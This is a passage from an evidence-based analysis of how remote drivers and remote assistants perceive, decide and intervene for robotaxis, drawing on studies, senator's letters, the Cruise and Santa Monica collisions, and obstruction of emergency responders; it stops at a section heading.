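In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues collected questionnaires from 16 remote drivers at five companies and interviewed four. Drivers said that cameras sometimes gave them a better view than a driver's seat, with less need to turn their heads. But they could not move their point of view, which made T-junctions difficult. For the same reason, a remote driver cannot lean over to see past a van. A well-placed camera may show what is beyond the van, but if none does, the vehicle has to creep forward.

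Distances are harder to judge on a flat screen. In a car, nearby objects shift against the background when the driver's head moves, and each eye has a slightly different view. A single camera image loses much of this depth information, and wide-angle lenses distort what remains. Small objects, such as feet visible under a van, can also be hard to see. One of the interviewed drivers described immense eye strain from trying to make out small objects, even at high resolution.

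Software can replace some of these judgements with measurements. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes the display used at Vay, whose remote drivers operate cars in Las Vegas. The display shows speed, acceleration forces, the current latency and the car's projected path, which is drawn as blue lines with an extra metre on either side to allow for things like opening car doors.

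Only some remote operators can hear the vehicle's surroundings. Vay's cars have external microphones that feed traffic noise to the driver's headphones. Zoox, a robotaxi company, refers to its assistants' "visual or audio information" in a letter quoted by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Drivers in the Oxford study disagreed about audio, but three found it useful, and it helped with detecting emergency vehicles. An operator without audio would not hear a siren or the engine of an oncoming car hidden by the van.

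Touch and balance are harder to transmit. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), which advised the British government, notes that slight changes in the feel of the steering wheel and brakes can reveal ice or oil on the road. Insurers told the Commission that remote drivers may not sense side winds or smell an engine fire. Linkov and Vanžura's *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (2021) recommends that tests of remote drivers include questions about speed and the slope of the road, because a driver on board senses both partly by feel.

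Remote drivers can read their vehicle's speed from a display, but not the speed of an oncoming car. Hardin and colleagues found that experienced drivers still missed the feeling of acceleration and the resistance of the steering wheel. Drivers of heavy goods vehicles wanted an alert when the vehicle starts to roll, which is hard to see on camera.

Engineers can also use touch to convey things that a driver would never feel. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), a Cranfield University experiment, 18 participants watched several displays while wearing a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. Such a vest could indicate that a motorcyclist was behind the vehicle, but not that the road was slippery.

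Most of these losses matter less in remote assistance. The ADS measures the vehicle's speed and controls the brakes, so the assistant does not need to feel speed or braking. The losses still matter when an assistant approves a path over a surface whose grip neither the assistant nor the ADS has tested, such as an icy verge.

### Eye contact

Drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first by looking at each other. With a good camera, a remote operator can see where a pedestrian is looking, but the pedestrian cannot see the operator. The vehicle can signal only with its lights, horn and movement.

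Hardin and colleagues report that remote drivers found indicators, hazard lights and headlights enough for signalling to other road users. The drivers had more trouble with people who misunderstood what the car was. One pedestrian mistook a remotely driven car for an automated one and jumped in front of it to see whether it would stop, which it did. Drivers also worried that people who noticed the empty seat would think the car was a runaway.

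Flashing the headlights can signal the van's driver to go ahead, but finding out whether the van is staying there requires a conversation. Someone on board can ask through the window. A remote operator needs a speaker, a microphone and a person willing to talk to a driverless vehicle. The Law Commission expects such conversations to be particularly difficult after a collision, when people may be angry or dazed and the operator cannot insist that an injured person move closer to a microphone.

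### What happened before the call

A remote operator who joins on request has not seen what led up to the stop, whereas a driver behind a stopped van may have seen it slow down, or passed it in the same place an hour earlier. In 2004 field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, cited in a review by Mutzenich and colleagues, operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation if they knew from the request that the vehicle's plan had failed, and 162 seconds on average if the request gave no cause. The vehicles were crossing several kinds of terrain, so the absolute times are a poor guide to robotaxis, but the ratio suggests that much of an operator's time goes into finding out why the vehicle has stopped.

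Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research showing that drivers who have been looking away from the road need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness, even though they are sitting in the car. If a remote operator takes just as long, the gap in traffic they saw when they connected may have closed before they can respond.

A remote assistant can therefore sensibly decide whether the vehicle may pass the van, but should usually leave the timing to the ADS. Waymo divides the work roughly this way. The division still loses some discretion, because a driver may decide to pass only because a particular oncoming motorist has just slowed down to let them through, and so decides whether and when to pass in a single judgement.

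Replaying video can show a remote operator some of what happened before a vehicle requested help, such as whether a van's hazard lights have been on all along or whether somebody has just climbed out. Waymo's agents can rewind the video, and other companies sell systems that store the few minutes before a request. However, the live scene keeps changing while the operator watches the replay.

Remote drivers face the same difficulty over a longer period. Hardin and colleagues surveyed remote drivers, who said they needed between a few minutes and an hour to feel immersed in a drive. One said they could not imagine wanting to swap drivers while a vehicle was moving, because it takes time to get one's bearings. An assistant who answers within seconds does not have time to become immersed.

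### How latency changes the picture

Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the operator's screen. During a delay of *t* seconds, a vehicle moving at *v* metres per second travels *d* = *v* × *t* metres. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), it travels about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds.

In 2026 Senator Markey's office also asked the seven companies for their average and worst latencies. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The answers from the other five are below, with the distance a vehicle travels at 30 mph during each delay added. Latencies are one-way, and a dash means the senator's report has no figure.

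| Company | Usual latency (ms) | Distance at 30 mph | Worst latency (ms) | Distance at 30 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | 2.0 m | – | – |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 | 3.4 m | – | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 1.3–1.9 m | 500 | 6.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 | 2.7 m | – | – |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 | 4.0 m | – | – |
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 | 1.1 m | – | – |
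| Zoox | – | – | 333 | 4.5 m |

The total delay includes the time it takes for the picture to reach the operator, for the operator to react, and for the command to reach the vehicle. At Motional, the two transmissions take a total of 380 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at 30 mph travels about 5 metres. If the operator also takes one second to react, the vehicle travels more than 18 metres between the event and the response.

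A remote driver repeats this loop with every small steering correction. Researchers disagree about how much delay a remote driver can handle. In *Operating in the Unknown*, Jernberg and Andersson (2025) found thresholds in earlier work ranging from 170 milliseconds, above which some studies report worse driving, to 500 milliseconds for simple tasks at low speed. Continuous driving seems to be impossible above 700 milliseconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance.

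Jernberg and Andersson also tested whether people notice a delay. In three simulator experiments, 114 participants drove through town and country with delays of between 74 and 289 milliseconds, and encountered hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. The researchers told only 26 of them about the delays. Of the other 88, only three suspected that the delay had changed, and two of them raced cars online. Others thought they were getting tired or the brakes were too stiff. The 88 still adapted their driving about as much as the people who knew.

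In a fourth experiment, 18 people drove a real vehicle remotely around a test track. Most noticed a change when the delay reached 495 milliseconds, though one participant noticed nothing. Operators can evidently manage moderate delay, but one who blames its effects on tiredness or the brakes does not realise that the video is delayed. This is a good reason to display the latency, as Vay does. Participants also drove the same course several times, so unlike real operators, they knew where the hazards were.

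A varying delay is often worse than a long but constant one, because a driver can learn to offset a constant delay by steering slightly early but cannot predict a varying one. The Law Commission makes this point about mobile networks, whose delays vary. Poor connections also force software to compress the video, so the operator sees less detail.

Delay in remote assistance matters most when the vehicle is moving. If a Waymo assistant takes two seconds to answer, a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres in that time, so the extra 1.3 metres it travels because of the longer network delay to an overseas assistant makes little difference. A moving vehicle needs software that can reject an outdated answer, however fast the network is.

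Parr, Harvey and colleagues argued in 2024 that lag causes fewer problems when the operator gives instructions for small manoeuvres than when the operator steers, and that stopping the vehicle gives the operator time to understand the scene. If the vehicle is stationary behind the van, a delay of 250 milliseconds doesn't change its position. An oncoming car at 50 km/h is 3.5 metres closer than it looks, but this hardly affects the decision because the vehicle needs about 140 metres to pass the van. The delay matters more with a cyclist who is about to draw level with the vehicle, because a few metres can determine whether it is safe to pull out.

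Judging by the companies' own figures, ordinary latency is a minor problem for remote assistance and a larger one for remote driving. Tesla permits remote driving but gave no latency figure. Its 10 mph limit helps, because a vehicle at that speed moves only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

### How remote drivers adapt

Experience makes up for some of what the screens leave out. Some of the drivers surveyed by Hardin and colleagues felt used to the latency after one or two drives, while others needed up to a couple of months, and one estimated about 500 kilometres. In the interviews, one driver reported needing six to eight weeks of training to feel completely comfortable, and another said it took up to six months for the brain to be "fully re-programmed". Judging depth and speed took the longest to learn.

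Measurements from Vay's cars broadly agree. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, found that drivers' control of the vehicle improved over about the first 600 kilometres. Their average speed levelled off at 21 to 25 km/h after about 400 kilometres. Detailed training on the local streets worked better than the other methods compared.

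Hans and Adamy examined 183 occasions on which a safety driver in the car had to correct one of 25 trainee remote drivers. The trainees drove 14,292 kilometres in total, so this happened about once every 78 kilometres. Errors included braking late for traffic signs and responding impatiently to other road users. They were most frequent during a driver's first 200 kilometres and became significantly less frequent after that.

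Vay funded both studies, but its vehicle records are better evidence of adaptation than drivers' memories. The main limitation is that Vay excluded the conditions in which the missing sense of grip would matter most. The cars in the error study drove only in daylight, on streets with limits of up to 35 mph, and never in rain, snow or ice.

Remote driving is hard even for drivers who have adapted to it. Of the 16 drivers in the Oxford survey, 69% found it more stressful than driving in the vehicle, and none found it less stressful. Most never drove for more than two hours at a time. They also reported driving more defensively than they would on board, which suggests that they knew their perception was worse and left a margin for it. A wider margin is safer, but it also means that a remote driver will sometimes wait behind the van when a driver on board would reasonably have gone.

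### Detachment from the consequences

The Law Commission worried that remote drivers, who run no risk of injury, might lose their instinctive understanding that their actions have real effects, and might have to fight the impression that they are playing a video game. Sustrans, a British walking and cycling charity, feared that a remote driver having a bad day might take out their aggression on the road.

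Working remote drivers reject this. "We don't have that sensation. Ever," one told Hardin and colleagues, and others agreed. Part of their stress came from fear that an accident would damage their company and the whole industry. Jernberg and Andersson's simulator participants also reacted strongly to events they knew were artificial. A simulated child behind a bus upset some of them so much that they missed the next hazard.

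The drivers' denials are weaker evidence than they sound, because few people would admit to treating a car full of passengers as a game, and some drivers hesitated to take part in a study that might show their industry in a bad light. The impatience of Vay's trainees shows that remote drivers do not always drive defensively. But drivers in ordinary cars are impatient too, and these errors became rarer with experience, so there is little sign that distance itself makes trained drivers careless.

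None of this evidence covers remote assistants. They never feel the vehicle respond to their hands, and they may look at a street for only a few seconds before the next request arrives. If detachment is a real danger, it is more likely among them than among people who drive for an hour at a time. It might also make them indifferent to the queue behind the vehicle. A driver on board can see that queue in the mirror and hear the horns.

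### What the vehicle's sensors add

Remote operators can also see things that a driver would miss. Cameras cover all sides of the vehicle at once, including its blind spots, and lidar works in the dark. A map can show that the solid line is there because of a junction 60 metres ahead. Other vehicles in the fleet may have passed the same van that morning.

Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation*, tested some of these advantages in remote assistance. In a simulation, 37 people helped an automated vehicle at a busy junction, with and without fog. They saw the junction from the driver's position, from above and behind the vehicle, or from directly overhead. In some trials the display used sensor data to draw boxes around other road users. The boxes compensated for the fog. They had also done so in an earlier study by some of the same researchers,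 where they reduced collisions when participants cleared a vehicle to turn left.

No viewpoint was best for everything. The driver's view makes objects easy to recognise but distorts distances. An overhead view preserves distances, but its unfamiliar angle makes objects harder to identify. For the van, an operator might want the driver's view to work out why it has stopped and the overhead view to check the space beside it, although switching between them takes time.

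Sensor data can also help when the connection is bad. *Assisting the Remote Assistant* (2024) describes frequent drops in bandwidth as a major obstacle to remote operation and proposes adding sensor data to the degraded video. Schrank and colleagues describe a related online study in which coloured lidar points improved people's situation awareness when visibility was low.

In fog, a remote assistant whose display draws boxes around detected objects may well perceive more than a driver on board, who has no such help. The experiments do not prove this, because they compared displays with each other and never with a person on board. The boxes mark only what the software has detected, and remote assistance is often needed because the software could not interpret something. An assistant who trusts the boxes may miss a pedestrian the software failed to detect. Similarly, an overhead view cannot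 show anything behind the vehicle that is outside its sensors' line of sight.

### Which judgements suffer and which improve

Remote operation probably does most harm to judgements that depend on other people's intentions. An operator may see the van's driver wave but be unable to tell whom the wave is for, and cannot check with a questioning look. Deciding when to stop yielding at a junction is similarly difficult because it relies on quick exchanges of small movements. In remote driving, delay adds to the difficulty. In remote assistance, the exchange is over before the assistant has understood it, so the ADS has to handle it alone.

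Vague rules about driving to suit the conditions are hard to apply from a distance. A remote driver who cannot feel the road may drive too fast on a slippery surface or too slowly on a dry one. Passing a van without leaving the lane requires judging width precisely, but a measured path on the screen may be more accurate than a driver's eye.

A remote operator should have much less trouble working out what kind of obstruction the van is, and may do it better than a driver on site. The operator can replay the van's arrival, look at it from several cameras and check whether other vehicles have reported it. The same is true of checking behind the vehicle before crossing the line, because all-round cameras can show a motorcyclist who would be in a driver's blind spot. Sensors record the facts needed for these judgements well, and the operator has time to look while the vehicle is stationary.

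A remote operator can perceive only some of what they need to decide whether to mount the pavement for an ambulance. Cameras can show people close to the vehicle on every side, but the height of the kerb is difficult to see on a flat image. An operator who joins only when the siren is audible has seconds to understand the street while the ambulance waits.

Other judgements depend on knowing what a scene means. The 2021 review gives the example of a crowd blocking the road. A driver might edge forward through people who are standing about, but not through people gathered around someone who is hurt. The picture on the screen can be clear in both cases, and a remote operator can often tell the difference. Local habits are harder to see. The remote drivers in the Oxford study considered knowledge of the streets essential, whereas half of Waymo's assistants work overseas. A driver who uses a street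 every day may know that a van stopped there with its hazard lights on is making a regular morning delivery and will move on within a minute, but someone seeing the street for the first time would not know this.

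## Who notices that a judgement is needed

A driver stuck behind a broken-down van notices that the lights at the junction have changed twice and nothing has moved, realises something is wrong, and starts looking for a way round. A remote assistant is usually helping another vehicle or waiting for work at that point, and learns about the van only if the software sends a request. The software therefore has to detect when it needs help, which Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the first serious safety concern with remote assistance.

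### Missed requests and needless requests

An automated driving system (ADS) can fail to request human help when it needs it, or request help when it doesn't. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Stopping Fails* that an ADS measures its uncertainty about what it has detected, where other road users will go and which path to take. Designers can trade one error against the other by choosing how much uncertainty triggers a request.

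Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 unusual scenes in a week, and 100 of them need a person. If the software sends a help request for 95 of those and for 5% of the other 9,900, 495 of its 590 requests are needless. A stricter threshold for sending requests might cut the needless ones to 99 but miss 20 of the scenes that need a person instead of 5.

Needless requests take up assistants' time. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could already handle dark traffic lights, but they sent so many requests to confirm what to do that the answers came late, according to a company statement quoted by LexisNexis. Missed requests are harder to count, because the control room has no record of a request that the software never sent. Even if companies published how often their staff step in, the figures would not include the times when they should have but didn't.

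Changing the setting does not help when the software misreads a scene with high confidence, because the same software determines whether to send a request. If it mistakes the van for the last vehicle in a queue, the driverless vehicle waits, as it should in a queue, and sends no request.

Designers can add triggers for human review that don't depend on the software interpreting the scene correctly. A timer could send a request after the vehicle has stood still for a minute, although it would also send one in ordinary traffic jams. The vehicle could stop after any contact with an object and wait until a person has looked. Passengers can press a help button and police officers can call the company, but both options rely on someone outside the company to notice the problem.

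### Watching all the time

A remote person who monitors vehicles continuously can act without waiting for a request. In *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024) analysed a hypothetical fleet of 100 to 300 driverless vehicles under constant remote supervision. Each vehicle is responsible for recognising when it must stop or change its plan, and the remote staff are a backup. They can override the vehicle's decision or direct it to a safe stopping place, but they cannot steer or brake it. Ma and colleagues count staff training in monitoring and intervention among the most important safety measures for such a fleet.

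A person watching the van on a screen could realise that it has broken down even if the software classifies it, with high confidence, as queuing in traffic, but it is difficult to stay attentive long enough to notice. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. When almost nothing happens, people stop expecting anything to happen and their minds wander. Reliable automation makes this worse, because each uneventful hour gives them more reason to think that checking is unnecessary.

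Waymo's crash rate in the insurers' comparison was 1.28 per million miles. At that rate, someone watching one car that averages 15 mph would cover 120 miles in an eight-hour shift and see a crash about once in 6,500 shifts, or 26 years. Situations that need judgement are much more common than crashes, but the watcher still has to pick them out of hours of ordinary driving. Koopman warns that complacency after long inactivity slows a remote safety driver's reaction when the software goes wrong.

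Safety drivers on board also struggle to stay attentive. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its safety driver had been looking at a phone. Ordinary drivers find this easier because they are steering and soon see a mistake in where the car goes. Automation takes that work away from supervisors in the car as well as those in a control room, so some of the loss of attention would remain if remote supervisors moved back into the vehicle.

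With on-demand assistance, the remote assistant doesn't have to wait a long time for something to happen, because each request comes with a definite task. But this works only if the software requests help and then waits for the answer.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company knew and what it told regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the car's data. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

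The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car nearer the kerb. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction against the signal. The table gives times in seconds before and after the Cruise car hit her.

| Time (s) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic is in her way |
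| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car's video and audio |
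| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The software had been tracking the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken at least another 1.1 seconds. Together, these exceed the 2.9 seconds available after the Nissan struck her.

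That calculation starts when the Nissan hits her. Koopman argues that a safety driver might have slowed down earlier, after seeing someone stranded in traffic. He also notes that the software could have avoided her completely by braking the moment she landed in the car's lane. It is therefore uncertain whether a driver on board would have prevented the first impact.

The case for a human was much stronger once the car had stopped. Exponent found that the software had placed the impact on the side of the car because its estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong. The software's instructions for this kind of side impact were to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

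After a collision, the software treated anything other than a vehicle or another large object as a possible person. The vehicle had hit something in that category and still moved off, so failing to recognise the object as a person did not cause the restart.

Within seconds, the car sent the control room a three-second video of the collision, and remote staff connected while the car was still moving. According to a Cruise employee's notes of later interviews, one saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts because one of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply. A longer video arrived about three minutes after the collision, but it did not show the dragging.

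Nobody could have answered in time, because the Cruise car started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. Waymo's cars keep driving while they wait for an answer, which is sensible if the question is about traffic cones but a bad policy when a person might be under the car. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised earlier cars for blocking traffic. He still recommends that cars wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision.

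Waiting would have given the remote staff a chance to prevent the dragging, but they could still have made the wrong decision. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible throughout in the left wide-angle camera, so someone who checked that view could have found her, but someone looking only at the road ahead might have approved the manoeuvre. Koopman imagines an operator doing that and asks how many people would consider the operator blameless.

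Continuous monitoring probably could not have stopped the car from setting off, but it might have shortened the seven seconds of dragging if the person watching had been able to stop the car remotely. A driver on board would have felt the impact and could have got out to look. Even Exponent, working for Cruise, concluded that an alert driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

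Koopman also found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander reported the crash two minutes after the impact. When rescuers arrived six minutes later, they asked the remote staff through the car's communication link to keep the vehicle still. Cruise's incident team then graded the event as a minor collision, based on information from the remote staff. A driver beside the car could have called for help and told the rescuers immediately that it had moved after the impact.

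Cruise paid for both investigations. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. The findings about the restart count against Cruise, which makes them more credible than the conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too.

### A collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was empty. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite direction and ran across the road between that car and the one in front. The Waymo car had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and was braking when it hit her.

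According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

Waymo's car stayed where it was until a person became involved, whereas Cruise's car moved before anyone could respond. Waymo's remote assistant also called emergency services, which nobody at Cruise appears to have done. This is good evidence that a remote person can deal sensibly with the minutes after a collision if the car waits for them.

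But Santa Monica was an easier case because the girl was clear of the car and could walk, so the assistant did not have to notice a person trapped underneath before moving it to the kerb. The NTSB is still investigating the cause of the collision and has not said how the assistant learned of it or what they checked before moving the car.

A driver on board could have gone to the girl, asked where it hurt, kept her out of the road and found an adult from the school. A remote assistant can call an ambulance but cannot do most of these things. A driver might also have driven more slowly past a line of parents' cars at the start of the school day, although nobody has shown that this would have prevented the collision. The assistant had no part in choosing the speed, because there was nothing to ask the assistant about until the girl ran out.

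### When a stopped vehicle is in the way

Stopping worked well in Santa Monica because nobody urgently needed the lane. Stopping is a safe default only if other people can wait or get round the vehicle until somebody takes charge. Tandon and colleagues argue that the concept of a minimal risk condition does not account for this. A stopped vehicle is less likely to hit something, but it can still block an ambulance or delay traffic.

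Their evidence is a table of 11 incidents reported between 2022 and 2026. In 2023, for example, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time on narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In bad weather in Austin, Texas, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Each of these vehicles could have been correctly following a safety procedure that made the road worse for other road users.

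The table shows that stopping can fail, but not how often. It lists only incidents that became public and doesn't count the stops that caused no trouble. Five of the 11 entries come from one hearing in the California legislature. One entry involves a food delivery robot, and some are failures to stop, such as a car that drove away from police officers. Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop for worsening the Cruise pedestrian's injuries, but Exponent's analysis shows that the car stopped and then dragged her, so that case supports stopping and waiting.

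Emergency scenes are the hardest test of stopping by default. After a shooting in downtown Austin killed three people in March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and a spokeswoman for the ambulance service told Axios that there was no significant effect on patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

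Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymo cars at a nearby junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police officers waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The Austin Chronicle reports that the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistants. Firefighters and police officers, who had more urgent things to do, were the ones who noticed that the cars needed a human decision.

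A driver on board would probably have understood the first wave and gone, and an officer could have shouted through the window if the driver hesitated. With a driverless car, the officer has to reach a remote assistant and explain the scene. *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that Austin officers told the city council it had taken up to three minutes to reach one in the past. In Dallas, a Waymo car blocked responders to a fatal gas explosion for more than three minutes while a remote worker asked for an officer's identification, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). It is reasonable to check who is giving orders, since anyone could claim to be a police officer, but a driver could have done so by glancing at the officer's uniform and patrol car.

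Better software could make some of these calls unnecessary. Tandon and colleagues describe a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, taking about 0.6 seconds. But researchers tested it in controlled conditions with a limited set of standard gestures, and smoke or poor weather could make gestures harder to read. An officer at a shooting may also improvise gestures. Software that detects a person waving but cannot interpret the wave should at least send a request and give it higher priority than a question about cones.

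In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. NHTSA (2026) described vehicles that blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failures a "functional insufficiency". He asked developers to make the problem a priority and said the agency would meet them by the end of the month.

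NHTSA gave no figures, so its letter does not show whether driverless vehicles obstruct responders more often than human drivers do. The agency had not opened a formal investigation when Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) appeared later that month. But the letter covers both kinds of failure: stopping in the wrong place, as when a vehicle blocks an ambulance, and not stopping soon enough, as when one drives past flares into a fire scene. Making vehicles stop more readily would reduce the second problem and probably increase the first.

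Axios suggested that companies must either improve their software or hire more remote staff for emergencies. Waymo already has a US-based Event Response Team of its most experienced assistants, who deal with police, collisions and towing. More staff would shorten the wait after an officer calls, but they would not help a car whose software fails to recognise the flares, because they would receive no request before it drove in. A driver on board would usually see the smoke from further back and turn off in time.

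Sometimes the remote worker knows what is wrong but cannot fix it. In California, highway patrol officers turned traffic round on a blocked road, but a Waymo car could not make the turn, although a driver on board could have. *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* quotes a recording, obtained by TechCrunch, of a remote assistant calling a 911 dispatcher to ask officers at the scene to drive the car away.

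## How the question and the permitted answers shape the decision

The vehicle's software sets both the question and the permitted answers before a request reaches the remote assistant. If the question is whether to go round a broken-down van, the assistant may think it best to let an ambulance past first, but have only two buttons, "yes" and "no". The screen's designer therefore partly determines how much judgement the assistant can use.

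### Four designs for one van

Designers can let a remote person help an automated driving system (ADS) in four main ways while the ADS keeps driving the vehicle. The table applies them to the van beside the solid line, with invented examples of what might appear on the screen.

| Design | What the assistant might see | What the assistant decides | What the software has already settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
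| Yes-or-no question | "Is this vehicle parked?" | One fact | That this fact is enough to decide what to do |
| Choice of paths | Three routes round the van, drawn on the scene | Which route to take, if any | Which routes are worth considering |
| High-level commands | Buttons such as "bypass", "wait", "progress slowly" and "honk" | The manoeuvre | How to carry it out |
| Waypoints | The scene and a drawing tool | The path | The speed and the moment of setting off |

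Companies combine these designs. Waymo's requests are often multiple-choice questions, according to a company statement that The Autopian quoted in *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention when needed feels needlessly alarmist*.

A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but the remote assistant may not know what the driverless vehicle will do with the answer. If the question about a van ahead is "Is this vehicle parked?", the truthful answer is "yes" even when the van's driver is about to climb out, and the driverless vehicle may pull out to pass just as the door opens. "May the vehicle cross the line to pass?" is a better question because the assistant knows what will follow and can refuse for any reason. But the assistant still can't answer "yes, once the ambulance has gone". Motional, a robotaxi company, gives its agents slightly more choice. The vehicle stops and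 sends a proposed plan, and the agent can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area.

An assistant who chooses from a list of paths doesn't have to judge whether the vehicle fits through a gap, because the software offers only routes it has assessed as drivable. Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, describe earlier systems that generated possible paths from lidar data, grouped similar ones and showed the operator a selection. Their own system usually offers at most three, because a longer list can overwhelm people. The best option may be missing from the list. For example, a driver who can't see past a van would ease forward half a metre and look again, but a list of routes round the van may not include that move.

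High-level commands come closer to what a driver can do. *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people who had operated remote ground vehicles or helped to develop them. The participants watched simulated road problems, such as a fallen tree and a police officer directing traffic, and suggested commands for each. They mentioned "continue" 51 times, "reroute" 45 times and "bypass" 39 times. They also wanted to sound the horn, flash the lights and talk to people outside the vehicle. With these commands, an assistant could move the vehicle slowly up to the van, ask the van's driver what was wrong and then go round.

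Participants most often suggested taking manual control, with 72 mentions. Many of them were used to driving vehicles remotely, so this may be habit. They may also have expected problems that no list of commands would cover.

Commands can be ambiguous too. When seven of the participants later reviewed sample screens, one pointed out that "progress slowly" could mean rolling on until further notice or moving a fixed distance and stopping. Five were reluctant to use "continue" for the fallen tree. The sample screens show only the commands that suit the problem the software has detected, with the most popular first and the rest under a "More commands" tab. If the software mistook the van for the end of a queue, the assistant would see commands for a queue first. The interviews are good evidence of what operators want, but they did not test whether commands lead to better decisions than other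 designs.

Waypoints give the assistant the most freedom over where the vehicle goes. The assistant marks points on the road and the vehicle works out how to follow them. In one example from Waymo, an assistant guided a car onto a private driveway, which Waymo's cars don't normally use, to make way for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. A considerate driver might have done the same, but a designer probably wouldn't have thought to provide a button for it.

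Drawing a path takes time and requires the operator to judge distances on a screen. Majstorović and Diermeyer add that operators often cannot tell which of the vehicle's normal limits a drawn path would break. Early versions also made vehicles stop and start repeatedly. Some interviewed operators suggested a variant called "point and go", in which the vehicle drives to a single point and waits for the next. This would suit the situation with the van, because the assistant could move the vehicle a little, look past the van and then decide.

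Giving the assistant more freedom does not always help. If the only uncertainty is whether an object is a plastic bag, a drawing tool wastes time and creates new opportunities for error. The danger is a question too narrow for the situation, which is hard to avoid because the software chooses the question when it does not fully understand the scene. A simple precaution would be to add "none of these" and "I can't tell" to every list of answers, and to let the assistant switch to a less restrictive tool.

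At some companies, a vehicle that encounters a stationary van may seldom send a request to an assistant. Motional told Senator Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by March 2026, because its vehicles had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These are shares of all interactions, so they do not show how far the total fell. Motional also says that path plans reviewed by people can become training data. An assistant's decision about one van, good or bad, can therefore influence how vehicles treat later ones without sending a request.

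### Approving a path outside the vehicle's limits

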